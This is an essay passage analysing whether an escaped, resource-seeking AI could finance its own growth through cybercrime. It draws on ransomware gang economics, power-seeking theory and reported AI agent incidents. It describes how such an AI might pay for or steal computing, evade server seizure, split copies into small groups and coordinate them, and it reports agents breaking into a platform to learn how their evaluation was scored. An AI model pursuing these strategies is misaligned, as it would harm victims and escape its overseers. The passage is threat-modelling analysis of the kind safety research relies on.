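Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put the argument on a mathematical footing. In their model, as Thorstad presents it, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward R. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, says how much the agent cares about later rewards. The power of a state s is then

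Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s now. Turner and colleagues proved that if the futures available from one state include a relabeled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards. Shutdown leads only to itself, so it tends to have little power. Wealth should tend to bring more power, since an agent with $1 million can do everything it could do with $1,000 and more. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents, those with γ close to 1, tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

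Two of Thorstad's objections bear on money. First, we can infer little about any particular agent from what holds for "most ways of shuffling the rewards". An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, whatever agents with shuffled values would do. Second, Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. By the theorem's logic, most agents would choose to go there, so developers could easily make them safe. But if a sensible agent would notice that these states are much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want. The same applies to money, because a fortune opens up many options that an agent may not care about.

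The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also finds the thesis weaker than its supporters suggest. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes his argument: agents with randomly chosen desires would have only a bias toward certain choices and might not make them. *The Veto Variable* tries to avoid this criticism by starting from premises about an agent's persistence, without assuming how goals are distributed. But it concedes that direction without magnitude yields "an incentive, not a prediction". Predicting the reinvestment rate requires the magnitude, because a mild bias toward saving is compatible with a rate of 20 percent or 95 percent, and the first table shows how far apart those are.

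Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth in it but may predict little, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The comparison with criminals is most useful when an AI is starting with almost nothing, but an AI at that stage is a long way from such power, so this is also when the claim is least informative.

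Even an AI that cared only about one goal would not always save. Suppose that each dollar it spends on the goal does equal good, and that a saved dollar becomes $1.50 after a year. If the AI is perfectly patient and safe, it should save. If it expects a better than one-in-three chance of losing everything within the year, a saved dollar is worth less than $1 on average, and it should spend now. So should a safe but impatient AI whose discount factor γ is below two-thirds. Naylor explains criminals' extravagance in the same way as the case of expected loss, and the explanation applies to any actor that expects to be shut down. An AI at serious risk of discovery might therefore reinvest less than is usually assumed, unless the investment made it safer.

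Evidence about what actual models pursue is limited, and little of it concerns money. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent. In an older experiment that Thorstad discusses, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests when keys were plentiful. It had come to treat a means as an end, as an AI trained to make money might. But the agent hoarded its keys, and an AI that hoarded money would not grow the way a reinvesting one does.

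More recent behavior suggests narrower aims. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, their main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation calculated scores, according to METR. An agent that wants a high score on its current task may take computing power or passwords to get it, but has no obvious reason to save resources for later. A model with longer-term aims might behave quite differently.

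### An AI's own running costs

An AI has to pay for the computers it runs on, unless it steals them. Suppose the 50 percent return in the earlier example is before this bill, and the bill is 30 percent of the AI's capital each year. If the AI reinvests 95 percent of the remaining 20 percent return, its capital grows about 5.7-fold in ten years instead of 49-fold. If the bill were 79 percent of its gross earnings, its capital would grow no faster than that of the gang that spends 80 percent of its profit on itself.

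Part of a criminal's private consumption is payment for his labor, because few people would risk prison for a business that never paid them. An AI's spending on computing likewise pays for its labor. The AI does have an advantage, because it can shut down copies that don't earn enough to cover their costs, whereas a gang member has living expenses even in a bad year. How much faster the AI could grow therefore depends less on its lack of interest in luxuries than on whether running a copy costs less than paying a criminal for the same work.

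## Labor: hired people or copies of a model

A copy of an AI model could replace a criminal only if it could do the criminal's daily work, much of which is dull. The work includes breaking into networks, but in the criminal businesses that researchers have managed to study, many hours go into renting servers, answering customers and checking that existing software still works.

### Upkeep

*Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) describes this upkeep in detail, drawing on underground forum discussions and eleven interviews with people who run "booters", services that knock a website or a rival gamer offline for a fee. The largest booters have dozens of servers. Somebody has to rent and configure them, move everything when a hosting company bans the account, and help customers whose payments fail. A booter still looks automatic from the outside, because customers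 can order an attack with no technical skill. Few competent people want the job of running the servers and helping customers, and a booter that loses one of them can quickly lose its reputation and customers.

Forums need upkeep too. Moderators read posts, handle complaints and throw out troublemakers, often for around $20 a month or for nothing, and forums without them fill up with spam. Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts, sold for several thousand dollars a copy until its source code leaked. Once nobody needed to buy it, people who knew the program charged a monthly fee to set it up and maintain it for others. According to Collier and colleagues, this kind of maintenance is boring enough to burn people out, and some services close as a result.

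A copy of a model would have some advantages over a hired person in upkeep jobs. It could watch servers overnight, and it has no obvious reason to burn out or leave for better pay. But upkeep never ends, so the copies would run up a computing bill every hour, even when nothing goes wrong.

### Conti's payroll

Booters are a small trade, and eleven interviews provide little evidence about how a large gang works. The best evidence comes from the internal chats of Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang whose victims included Ireland's health service. A Ukrainian security researcher leaked the chats in February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine.

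*Money Over Morals* (2023) analyzes more than 168,000 of these messages. In one, a manager called Mango sends the gang's leader, Stern, a list of five teams and their monthly pay. The main team had 52 people. Another 16 were reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works, and smaller teams did research and gathered information. The list totals 81 people and $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. Sophos' *Gold Ulrick leaks reveal organizational structure and relationships* dates a payroll message for 81 people to June 29, 2021, and puts the average Russian salary at about $540 a month.

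Mango's teams were only part of the gang. The researchers traced $21.9 million in salary payments over about 20 months, or more than $1 million a month. A few senior people took a good deal of it, and one manager received $1.2 million.

Conti's headcount was unstable. According to Krebs on Security (2022), Mango counted 62 employees on July 18, 2021 and 87 on July 30. Several times the gang fired many people at once after its own security was breached. Others burned out, and rival gangs tried to hire away some of the best. In May 2021 Stern wanted 100 more people for one type of job. When Conti advertised posts at $2,000 a month, commenters on the forums said it was recruiting "galley slaves". Mango answered that some of its coders earned $5,000 to $10,000.

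Much of the work was as tedious as the work at a booter. One employee's job was to check about every four hours that antivirus programs did not recognize the gang's software, because Microsoft kept updating its antivirus program. Staff worked staggered shifts so that someone was always available to fix technical problems or answer a victim.

Several times a week, somebody at Conti asked the managers for money to pay overdue bills for servers and web addresses. In September 2020 the gang forgot to renew one address and probably lost control of a set of hijacked computers as a result. Another time, the fund for such bills was short by $1,240, though the group took in millions. An AI might keep better accounts, but software that pays bills on time has existed for decades, and Conti evidently made poor use of it.

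Conti's hiring also bears on Shulman's claim that an AI could recruit people under false appearances. The gang advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, and some of the programmers it hired did not know what the work was for. They asked why their employer had no name, paid in cryptocurrency and talked to them only through an encrypted messenger. Many worked there anyway. An AI could presumably hire programmers the same way, though it would also face the same turnover and suspicion, and any employee might leak the chats.

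A gang that replaced its staff with copies of a model would save on salaries. These made up at least 70 percent of the $31.2 million in Conti expenses that the researchers identified, and up to 88 percent counting payments that mixed salary with reimbursement. But these figures leave out the gang's most expensive labor, the affiliates who broke into victims' networks in return for a share of the ransom. When the researchers could see a payment split in fixed proportions, the core group kept between 5 and 40 percent, most often 20 percent. At 20 percent, an affiliate would get $800,000 of a $1 million ransom, enough to pay an average employee for 37 years. So an AI that could do only the testers' work would save a gang fairly little. One that could do the affiliates' work would be worth far more, and if it acted for itself it could keep the whole ransom.

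Conti's profits are harder to estimate. The researchers found $77.9 million in ransoms against the $31.2 million in expenses, but the ransoms include the affiliates' share. On the other hand, the researchers certainly missed some payments, since the analysis firm Chainalysis counted $180 million for 2021 alone.

### When an attempt pays

Cheaper labor does more than raise the profit on existing crimes. It also makes some crimes profitable that were not worth the trouble before. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, works out when this happens. He calls a target viable if attacking it would yield money. Let d be the share of viable targets in a population, G the net profit from a viable one, and C the cost of an attempt. An attacker who cannot tell the targets apart makes money by attacking everyone if

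d > C / (G + C)

G + C is the gross gain, the amount the attacker takes from a victim before costs. The rule requires the share of viable targets times the gross gain to exceed the cost per attempt. Suppose a viable victim yields $2,000. If an attempt takes $20 worth of somebody's time, at least 1 percent of targets must be viable. If an attempt costs $0.20, 0.01 percent is enough, or one target in 10,000.

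Some crimes have always been cheap to scale up. Doubling the number of people who receive a spam message costs the sender almost nothing. A later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016), calls such attacks scalable and argues that they are a minority. Most types of attack need some effort for each target, so the total effort grows in proportion to the number of targets. For example, a fraudster who writes to one particular employee has to read up on that employee first, and one who poses as a friend stranded in London has to answer the replies.

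The Nigerian scam combines both types. It begins with spam and continues as a long correspondence with everyone who answers, and most of the work is in the correspondence. In one collection of scam emails that Herley examined, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria, even though the country's name is now widely associated with fraud. He argues that this saves labor, because the story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, after the scammer had spent hours writing to them, and leaves the most gullible.

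If a model could handle the correspondence for a few cents, a scammer could tell a more believable story and accept that some people will back out. Cheap labor would also make other crimes that depend on personal attention worthwhile, such as long confidence tricks against people of modest means, emails tailored to junior employees as well as finance directors, and extortion of firms too small to justify a negotiator's time. It could also make it worthwhile to search rarely used software for flaws.

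Attackers usually choose their targets instead of attacking everyone, and cheaper attempts also let them profitably attack more of the viable ones. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times the cost of an attempt, and the attacker can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90 percent of the time. If 10 percent of people are viable, it is profitable to attack about 82 percent of the viable ones. If only 1 percent are viable, it is profitable to attack just 34 percent of them, because the rest are too hard to tell apart from non-viable targets. By the same formula, making attempts ten times cheaper would raise that 34 percent to about 80 percent.

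Low costs also help an attacker who starts with little money. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If each attempt costs $20, a budget of $10,000 buys 500 attempts, and Herley calculates a 60 percent chance that the money runs out before the attacker finds a victim. If each attempt costs $0.20, the same 500 attempts cost $100. This difference is important for an AI that has to grow from almost nothing.

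Attackers also need to learn who is worth attacking, and according to Herley they might need hundreds of known victims to learn from. If one person in 10,000 is viable, finding the first 100 by attacking at random takes about a million attempts. That costs $20 million at $20 an attempt, or $200,000 at $0.20. At the lower cost, the attacker would just break even by taking $2,000 from each of the 100 victims.

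Criminals have costs besides labor. Herley thinks turning access into money is much harder than getting access. Stolen bank passwords sell for a tiny fraction of what is in the accounts, because thieves have more passwords than money mules, and a mule can make only one or two transfers before the bank starts reversing them. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Cheap copies of a model would not supply bank accounts. If mules and other helpers took half of each $2,000, the share of targets that must be viable would double. If attempts became cheap for everyone, more attackers would compete for a finite supply of victims.

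### How much of the work AI has done

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to spy on about 30 organizations. The company said the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The model also made mistakes, such as listing passwords that did not work among its findings. Hughes and colleagues note that the automation mostly ran ordinary, freely available tools at greater scale, and they cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate.

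If every task took the same time, automating 80 to 90 percent of them would let one person run five to ten times as many attacks, which is a large gain for a human gang. But if an AI has no human partner, the whole attack could fail if it can't do the remaining 10 to 20 percent. Spying is also easier than theft in one respect, because spies don't need to turn what they steal into money.

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, reported as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from beginning to end (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). The agent got in through a known software flaw, stole passwords, moved on to a company's database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it found the cause in 31 seconds. But it never saved the decryption key, so the victim could not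 have recovered the data even by paying, and victims would soon stop paying a ransomware gang that regularly made this mistake.

Sysdig later clarified that a person had chosen the victim and supplied the infrastructure for the attack. This makes JadePuffer weaker evidence about an AI acting for itself. In Herley's analysis, choosing targets is one of the hardest parts of the business, and renting infrastructure usually requires money and an account. Still, the case shows that a model can do most of an affiliate's technical work against a real company.

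The most systematic evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. It builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model gets in attacking them. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No defenders are watching, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with a foothold in the network. In results from spring 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed this network in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10.

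These conditions favored the attacker, since a real company might notice the intruder and remove it. Still, the results show that a model can carry out a long, skilled break-in on its own when nobody is defending the network.

### What a copy must earn

In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (April 2026) estimated the cost of completing "The Last Ones" with Mythos Preview. An earlier version of the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so he put the cost of one success at $2,900 to $3,500. A human expert at British rates would have charged $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours. At the institute's estimate of 20 hours, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the model. If each run cost the same, one success with the later version, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, would cost $1,450 to $1,750.

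Criminals, though, pay less than British consultants charge. Conti paid its employees an average of $1,800 a month, or about $210 for 20 hours' work, assuming a 40-hour week. One of its better coders, on $5,000 to $10,000 a month, cost between $580 and $1,150 for the same time. Even at $1,450 per success, the model would cost more than either of them, though the ordinary employee probably could not have broken into the network. The model would still cost far less than an affiliate who takes 80 percent of a large ransom.

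For an AI to grow through copies, each copy has to earn more per hour than the computing it uses. Suppose an attempt takes h hours of computing at a price of c per hour and brings in G with probability p. The copy covers its costs if

p × G > c × h

Herley's rule applies here too, with computing as the cost of an attempt. Bowley's figures imply a cost of roughly $900 per attempt. To break even, the AI has to succeed 45 percent of the time if a success brings in $2,000, but only 0.9 percent of the time, or about once in 110 attempts, if it brings in $100,000. If computing were ten times cheaper, both percentages would be ten times lower. At $900, a full network break-in would rarely be worth trying against a private individual, but an AI attacking companies could fail nearly every time and still make money. An attempt succeeds in this calculation only if the AI receives the money, whereas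 the institute's tests measured only whether it gained access.

The $900 estimate is for a model that a company already runs. An AI that had escaped with its own weights would have to rent or steal hardware. If it needed a server with eight data-center chips, and each chip rented for $3 an hour, the server would cost $24 an hour however many copies ran on it. The server can process text for many copies at once, so the cost per copy falls as copies are added, up to the server's capacity. These figures are illustrative, since rents vary and the largest models may need several such servers.

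| Copies sharing the server | Cost per copy per hour | Cost per copy per month, running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24.00 | about $17,500 |
| 10 | $2.40 | about $1,750 |
| 40 | $0.60 | about $440 |

Running one copy on the server costs almost as much as ten Conti employees. With ten copies on the server, each costs about as much as one employee but works more than four times as many hours. An AI that starts with almost nothing therefore pays the most per copy at the beginning. With $1,000 it could run the server for less than two days, and before then it would have to find work for the other copies or earn enough with one to keep the server running.

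Later on, what the next copy would add matters more than what the average copy earns. Suppose 100 copies earn a total of $200 an hour, and 200 copies earn $250, because the second hundred mostly go after the same victims. The average copy then earns $1.25 an hour, about twice its $0.60 cost. But the second hundred add only $0.50 each, so the AI would have been better off without them. Growth through copies stops when an extra copy would add less than it costs, even if the business as a whole is very profitable.

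Server rent can also come due while a ransom is still being negotiated, which may take weeks and bring in nothing. When Conti forgot to pay a bill, it lost hijacked machines but kept its staff. If an AI fails to pay for its server, the hosting company shuts off the server and the copies of the model working on it.

An AI could avoid paying for computing by using stolen accounts, which would leave the owners to pay. The JadePuffer agent collected passwords for cloud companies and AI providers. Each stolen account would work only until the owner saw the invoice or the provider noticed the unusual activity. The AI would then need another, so some of its copies would have to spend their time stealing accounts for the rest. Herley argues more generally that if attacks required no resources, criminals would attack everybody continuously, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic.

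### Why criminals have been slow to adopt AI

Hughes and colleagues found little sign on underground forums that criminals are using AI heavily, as one would expect by now if it can do so much of the work. From their database of 100 million posts, they selected 97,895 discussions that matched AI-related search terms and began between November 2022 and December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. They later added a smaller sample running to July 2026.

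Researchers found almost no forum discussion of using AI agents for the kind of upkeep that limits many criminal businesses, such as running servers, managing botnets or cashing out. Forum members mostly used AI to fill websites with text, run social media accounts and carry on romance scams. During 2026, Claude became a common tool for ordinary programming, and a few people began to give agents dull administrative tasks. In a typical post since January, the writer announces that they have finished a piece of software with AI's help, then complains that it makes no money.

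The study covers forums that anyone can join. A gang like Conti would not discuss its methods there, and a person with a profitable trick has good reason to keep quiet. The researchers reply that if AI had really changed cybercrime, someone would already be selling tools or guides for it, as happened with earlier innovations. This argument is persuasive for small-time crime, but less so for closed groups that have no need to sell anything.

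Criminals' slow adoption of AI is evidence about an AI acting for itself only if the AI would face the same obstacles. One obstacle is that commercial models refuse to help with crime. Forum members complain that the tricks for getting around these refusals are hard to find and usually stop working within days. An AI seeking money for itself would not have to get around its own refusals, though its developer's monitoring might catch it if it still ran on the developer's servers. The obstacle is also shrinking for people. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, models that anyone can download now trail the leading ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten, and their safeguards are easy to bypass.

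Forum members also say that AI helps mainly those who already know enough to catch its mistakes. This was a sensible complaint about the models of 2024 and 2025, but it applies less to models that can carry out a 32-step attack on a network by themselves.

Other obstacles would affect an AI just as much. Most small-time cybercriminals already use programs that others have written and that cost little or nothing, so a model that writes new ones saves them hardly any money. The trades in which AI did spread, such as ad-funded websites, were already crowded, and automation crowded them further. Forum members reported lower earnings per page and responded by producing more pages. An AI with thousands of copies would face the same falling returns there. The forums are therefore weak evidence about what an AI can do, but fairly good evidence that extra technical labor earns little where customers,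 victims or ways of cashing out are scarce.

AI might also make human criminals cheaper to hire. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that many forum members are panicking about losing their day jobs in IT to AI, and that this could push them and others further into crime. A resource-seeking AI would then have more people to hire, but also more competitors for the same victims.

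## Trust: why illegal firms stay small

An employee of a criminal business can send its boss to prison, so the boss has to consider loyalty whenever he hires someone, borrows money or takes a partner. Economists have argued that this keeps illegal firms small. An AI might avoid that limit if copies of a model can trust one another, in which case the small size of criminal gangs would be poor evidence of how large an AI's operation could grow.

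### Reuter's theory

The classic account is Peter Reuter's *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, an essay from 1983. Reuter, an economist at the RAND Corporation, had taken part in a study of illegal lotteries, bookmaking and loansharking in New York in the mid-1970s. The study found many small, competing, often short-lived businesses, although American officials had claimed since the 1950s that the Mafia controlled such markets. One group of bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because it could not find and coerce all its competitors.

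The essay starts from three effects of illegality. Courts will not enforce contracts, the police can seize assets whenever they find them, and everyone who takes part risks arrest. Reuter also assumes that the police will usually let a minor figure stay free in exchange for informing on a more important one, which makes every employee a potential witness against the boss.

The boss can respond by dividing up the business so that few employees know who he is. He can also pay high wages for loyalty, threaten people, or hire relatives. All of these have drawbacks. Even threats raise the wage bill, because a boss who punishes suspected informers will sometimes punish an innocent employee, and the staff will want extra pay for that risk.

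Employees also have reason to fear each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each employee has a 2 percent chance per year of informing on everyone he works with, and that each wants $100,000 to compensate for being caught. In a group of 50, the chance that at least one of a worker's 49 colleagues informs is 1 − 0.98^49, or about 63 percent, so he will ask for about $63,000 extra a year. In a group of five, the chance is about 8 percent, so he will ask for about $8,000. Small groups reduce this extra pay, but they lose the savings of large-scale production and need more managers, who may be able to identify the boss.

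A boss must also decide whether to hire specialists or buy their services from other criminals. Reuter thinks the theory does not settle this, because a supplier who becomes an employee is more loyal but also learns more. The illegal firms he looked at mostly bought from outsiders. Marijuana importers, for example, used independent pilots. One likely reason is that training employees makes little sense when they may soon be in prison.

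Reuter suggests that the lack of outside credit may matter most in keeping illegal firms small. A bank that lends to an airline can read its audited accounts and repossess the planes. An illegal firm keeps few records, and no reputable auditor would check them. Its lender cannot count on recovering collateral that the borrower keeps, and if the borrower goes to prison, whoever takes over can deny the debt. Careful borrowers cannot prove that they are careful, so lenders charge them the same high rate as reckless ones. The careful ones then stop borrowing, which leaves lenders with the riskiest borrowers. Silent partners have a similar problem, because the manager can lie to them about the profits.

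The firm must therefore fund its growth from its own earnings. This is a serious constraint for an illegal lottery, which has a modest cash flow and needs a large reserve to pay winners. It may hardly matter to a heroin importer, who can double his capital with one successful deal.

Selling the firm is also difficult. Customers are loyal to the agent they deal with, anyone can copy the firm's name, and the staff may try to take over from a new owner by force. Such firms often pass to a relative, if they survive at all. Their growth is usually limited to what the founder can achieve in his working life, which prison may cut short. As he ages, he has reason to put more of the profits into legal property that his children can inherit.

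Reuter argues that an illegal firm will be smaller than a legal one in the same trade would be, but he gives no maximum size. Conti's payroll of more than 80 people is therefore compatible with the theory, since a legal company with Conti's revenue might well have employed several hundred. Reuter also allows for exceptions, such as a city where a single corrupt police force has undisputed control and can protect a monopoly.

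### Why mafias last

The Sicilian Mafia is more than a century old, which seems hard to reconcile with the argument so far. Paoli (2002), in *The paradoxes of organized crime*, resolves the conflict by distinguishing illegal markets from lasting criminal organizations. She largely agrees with Reuter about the markets. In her account, even the Medellín and Cali drug "cartels" were loose combinations of family firms that pooled their shipments to spread the risk of seizure. The cocaine traveled in small bundles, marked to show which firm owned them. The Medellín coalition quickly fell apart after its leader, Pablo Escobar, died.

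The Sicilian and Calabrian mafias, the Chinese Triads and the Japanese Yakuza have lasted much longer, but they arose before modern illegal markets and for reasons other than trading in them. A ritual makes each new member a "brother" for life, with an open-ended duty to help the others. A common fund supports the families of members in prison. Paoli argues that these bonds reduce betrayal and allow members who have never met to do business together. But members mostly run their own ventures, and the Calabrian mafia consists of about ninety separate families, so even these organizations have little in common with a large company.

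Mafias, then, brought trust into illegal markets from outside. Copies of a model might do the same, since they too share an origin that predates any crime they commit together. Whether this would make them loyal to each other depends on their goals.

### Trust among strangers online

Online criminals have built a large industry even though they have no initiation rituals, often don't know a partner's name, and usually can't use violence against one who cheats them. One would expect people in that position to work alone or in very small groups. In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus asks how they built the industry, drawing on interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former criminals.

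His answer is that online forums do some of the work of courts. They publish customers' reviews of sellers, require existing members to vouch for new ones, and ban cheats. Arbitrators read both sides' chat logs and rule on disputes. For a fee of 3 to 5 percent, a trusted third party holds the buyer's money in escrow until the goods arrive.

The courts that cybercrime forums use to settle disputes are weak. At Darkode, an elite forum that police closed in 2015, 12.5 percent of disputes ended with a ban and 9.4 percent with an order to compensate the victim. About 77 percent had no clear outcome of this kind. Lusthaus points out that ordinary courts also leave many cases unresolved, and his better evidence that forums help criminals cooperate is historical. In the 1990s, profit-seeking hackers mostly worked alone and met in chat rooms that kept no record of who had cheated whom. Cooperation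 grew quickly after forums with permanent records replaced the chat rooms around 2000.

Forums did not solve the problem of informers. In the mid-2000s an FBI agent, Keith Mularski, joined DarkMarket, a leading forum, under a false name and became one of its administrators. After the arrests that followed, many experienced criminals withdrew into small circles of people they already knew. Lusthaus writes that a cybercriminal firm sometimes has fewer than ten members. Such small groups are roughly what Reuter's theory predicts when the danger of informers increases.

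Criminals who use escrow must still trust the escrow holder. In 2015 the operators of Evolution, an online drug market, disappeared with about $12 million of their users' money. Lusthaus says such thefts are relatively common in drug markets and rarer in markets for malware and stolen data, where some guarantors have spent years building a reputation.

A guarantor's temptation to run off with the money he holds depends on how long he expects to stay in business. Suppose he holds $12 million and earns $2 million a year in fees. If he expects to last another ten years, honesty is worth $20 million to him, so he should stay. If he thinks the police will shut him down within four years, it is worth at most $8 million, so he does better to run. Police pressure can therefore destroy trust between criminals before anyone is arrested.

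### The operation against LockBit

The police later used this weakness deliberately. Like Conti and GandCrab, the ransomware group LockBit relied on affiliates. It accounted for a quarter of all victims named on ransomware gangs' websites in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025).

Gray, Manatova and colleagues, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, explain how LockBit operated with little trust. In most ransomware schemes, the operator collects the ransom and passes on the affiliate's share, so the affiliate has to rely on the operator's honesty. LockBit let affiliates collect the ransom themselves but kept control of the decryption tool until they had paid its commission, typically 20 percent. If an affiliate kept everything, the victim's files would stay locked, and future victims would have less reason to pay him.

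In February 2024 an international police operation seized 34 of LockBit's servers, 200 cryptocurrency accounts and the website on which the group threatened its victims. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes how the police used the site to expose affiliates and LockBit's broken promises. The group had told victims that it would delete their data once they paid, but it did not routinely do so. It had also announced that it had expelled an affiliate for attacking a children's hospital. According to *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, a May 2024 statement by Britain's National Crime Agency, the affiliate had stayed and built another 127 attacks.

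The same statement named LockBit's leader, who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. It reported 69 active affiliates, down from 194, and a 73 percent fall in monthly attacks in Britain. Exposure, fear of arrest and the loss of servers all came at once, so nobody can say how much of the decline was due to lost trust.

Gray and colleagues also report that the share of attacks that led to payment fell from 54 percent to 11.5 percent, but the two figures may not be comparable. The first matches the share of affiliates who were ever paid, among those who built attacks (80 of 148, by the police figures). The second matches 18 ransoms from 156 attack programs aimed at companies. The fall in the number of affiliates is firmer evidence.

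SC Media's headline also overstates the result. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) reports that LockBit was still naming four to ten alleged victims a week in August and early September 2026. Most of these claims are unconfirmed, but the group evidently still exists.

Many of its affiliates moved elsewhere or set up on their own. In July 2026, *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (Palmer, 2026) described a trade that was growing and splitting into more groups. By October, two groups, The Gentlemen and Qilin, dominated it, according to *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026). Even so, a group does not need to be large to take a large share of the market. The Japanese news site ScanNetSecurity (2026) reports that one of the leading groups has only nine core members and reached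 the top within months by using AI and affiliates.

### Reuter's constraints applied to an AI

A copy of a model faces no prison sentence, so the police cannot offer it a shorter one in exchange for evidence. It also does not need to be paid to stay loyal. In the earlier example, fifty people working together would each want an extra $63,000 a year because their colleagues might talk. An AI using fifty copies of itself would not have to pay this, so it could keep the savings of working in a large group.

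Capture is more dangerous for an AI in one way, though. An arrested employee can tell the police only what he knows and is willing to say. If investigators seize a server that holds the model's weights, they can run the model and question it thousands of times under different conditions. They may also find its notes, because copies do not automatically share memories and have to coordinate through messages and files. Reuter's entrepreneurs avoided keeping such records. Encryption would help, but an AI would still have reason to divide its copies into small groups and tell each group little.

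An AI could do without outside suppliers more easily than a human gang could. The same model can write software, negotiate with victims and keep accounts without a training period for each job, whereas a gang would have to hire several specialists and trust them all.

A resource-seeking AI would not need an heir, because a model does not age, and if one copy stops, another can continue from its notes. Its business could keep growing past the working life of any human founder. But models do become outdated. After a year or two, an AI might find that it could earn much more by handing its business to a newer model. It would then have to judge whether the newer model had the same goals, and it could lose everything if it guessed wrong. If it kept the business, it would have to compete with outdated abilities. An AI that could improve itself would face a milder version of the same choice.

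An escaped AI would still be unable to get outside credit. No court would help a lender recover money from it, and the lender could not check its accounts or be sure that it would still be running next month. Cryptocurrency allows some loans without a court, because a program can hold the borrower's collateral and sell it if the borrower fails to repay. But such loans usually require collateral worth more than the loan, so they are little use to a borrower who starts with almost nothing. The AI would have to fund its growth from its profits, as a gang does.

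The police could still seize the AI's servers, as they seized LockBit's, which would stop the copies running on them just as an unpaid hosting bill would.

### Would copies cooperate?

The advantages in hiring and succession depend on the copies working together. They might not, because copies with identical weights may still have different aims.

If fifty copies of an AI each want to keep themselves running, they have fifty different aims, because each wants a different copy to survive. They would be rivals for the last available server. But if they all want the same change in the world, such as a cure for a disease, it does not matter to any of them which copy brings it about. Training might produce either kind of aim, or a mixture.

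For example, two copies of an AI might have access to the same wallet. If both leave it invested, each ends up with $3 million. If one empties it, that copy gets $5 million and the other gets nothing. If both try to empty it, they get $1 million each. Copies that care only about their combined total will leave the money alone, because that gives a higher total whatever the other copy does. If the other leaves the money, the total is $6 million instead of $5 million, and if the other tries to empty the wallet, it is $5 million instead of $2 million.

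Copies that each want the money for themselves face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by grabbing the money, whatever the other does. They might still cooperate if they reason that a copy with the same weights will probably make the same choice. If p is the probability that it does, leaving the money has an expected value of 3p million dollars, and grabbing it has an expected value of p + 5(1 − p) million. Leaving it is better if p is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Some decision theorists reject this calculation because one copy's choice does not cause the other's, and they would advise both to grab. Nobody knows which way a future model would reason. Even if it accepted the calculation, p would fall as the copies' situations became less alike.

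Copies of a model could be in very different situations, and a model's behavior depends on its instructions and on what it has read since it started. One copy might be stealing money while another, with the same weights, checks payments for a bank's fraud department and may well report the first. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together, but by METR's account many others that had been in contact with them did not join the attack.

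Because copies of an AI are similar, an argument or trick that made one defect could work on the rest. In a gang of 50 people who each have an independent 2 percent chance of informing in a given year, there is only a 36 percent chance that nobody informs, but when anyone does, it is usually only one or two people. If 50 copies had the same 2 percent chance of defecting but always made the same choice, there would be a 98 percent chance that none defected and a 2 percent chance that they all did. Real copies would probably fall somewhere between these extremes.

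The copies would also have to recognize each other. Mularski had to learn to pass as a criminal, but an AI's developer presumably still has the same weights and could instruct the model to pose as a fellow fugitive. The impostor's style and knowledge would do little to expose it. Copies could demand a secret cryptographic key as proof of identity, but police who seized one server might find the key on it.

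Copies with a stable common aim would probably trust each other far more than the members of most gangs do, so Reuter's theory would give little reason to expect their groups to stay small. But this assumes that the aim is stable and shared, and copies of a model that behaves consistently in a laboratory might not keep the same aim after months of working separately.

### Trading with people

An AI that deals with human criminals faces most of the trust problems they face. It would join a forum with no reviews and nobody to vouch for it. It could run hundreds of accounts and have them praise one another, but experienced buyers already discount praise from strangers. A former cybercriminal told Lusthaus that he looked for good reviews from people he knew and trusted. The AI could build real reputations by trading honestly for months, but this would use computing power and delay its growth.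 It could also use arrangements like LockBit's, in which each side holds something the other needs.

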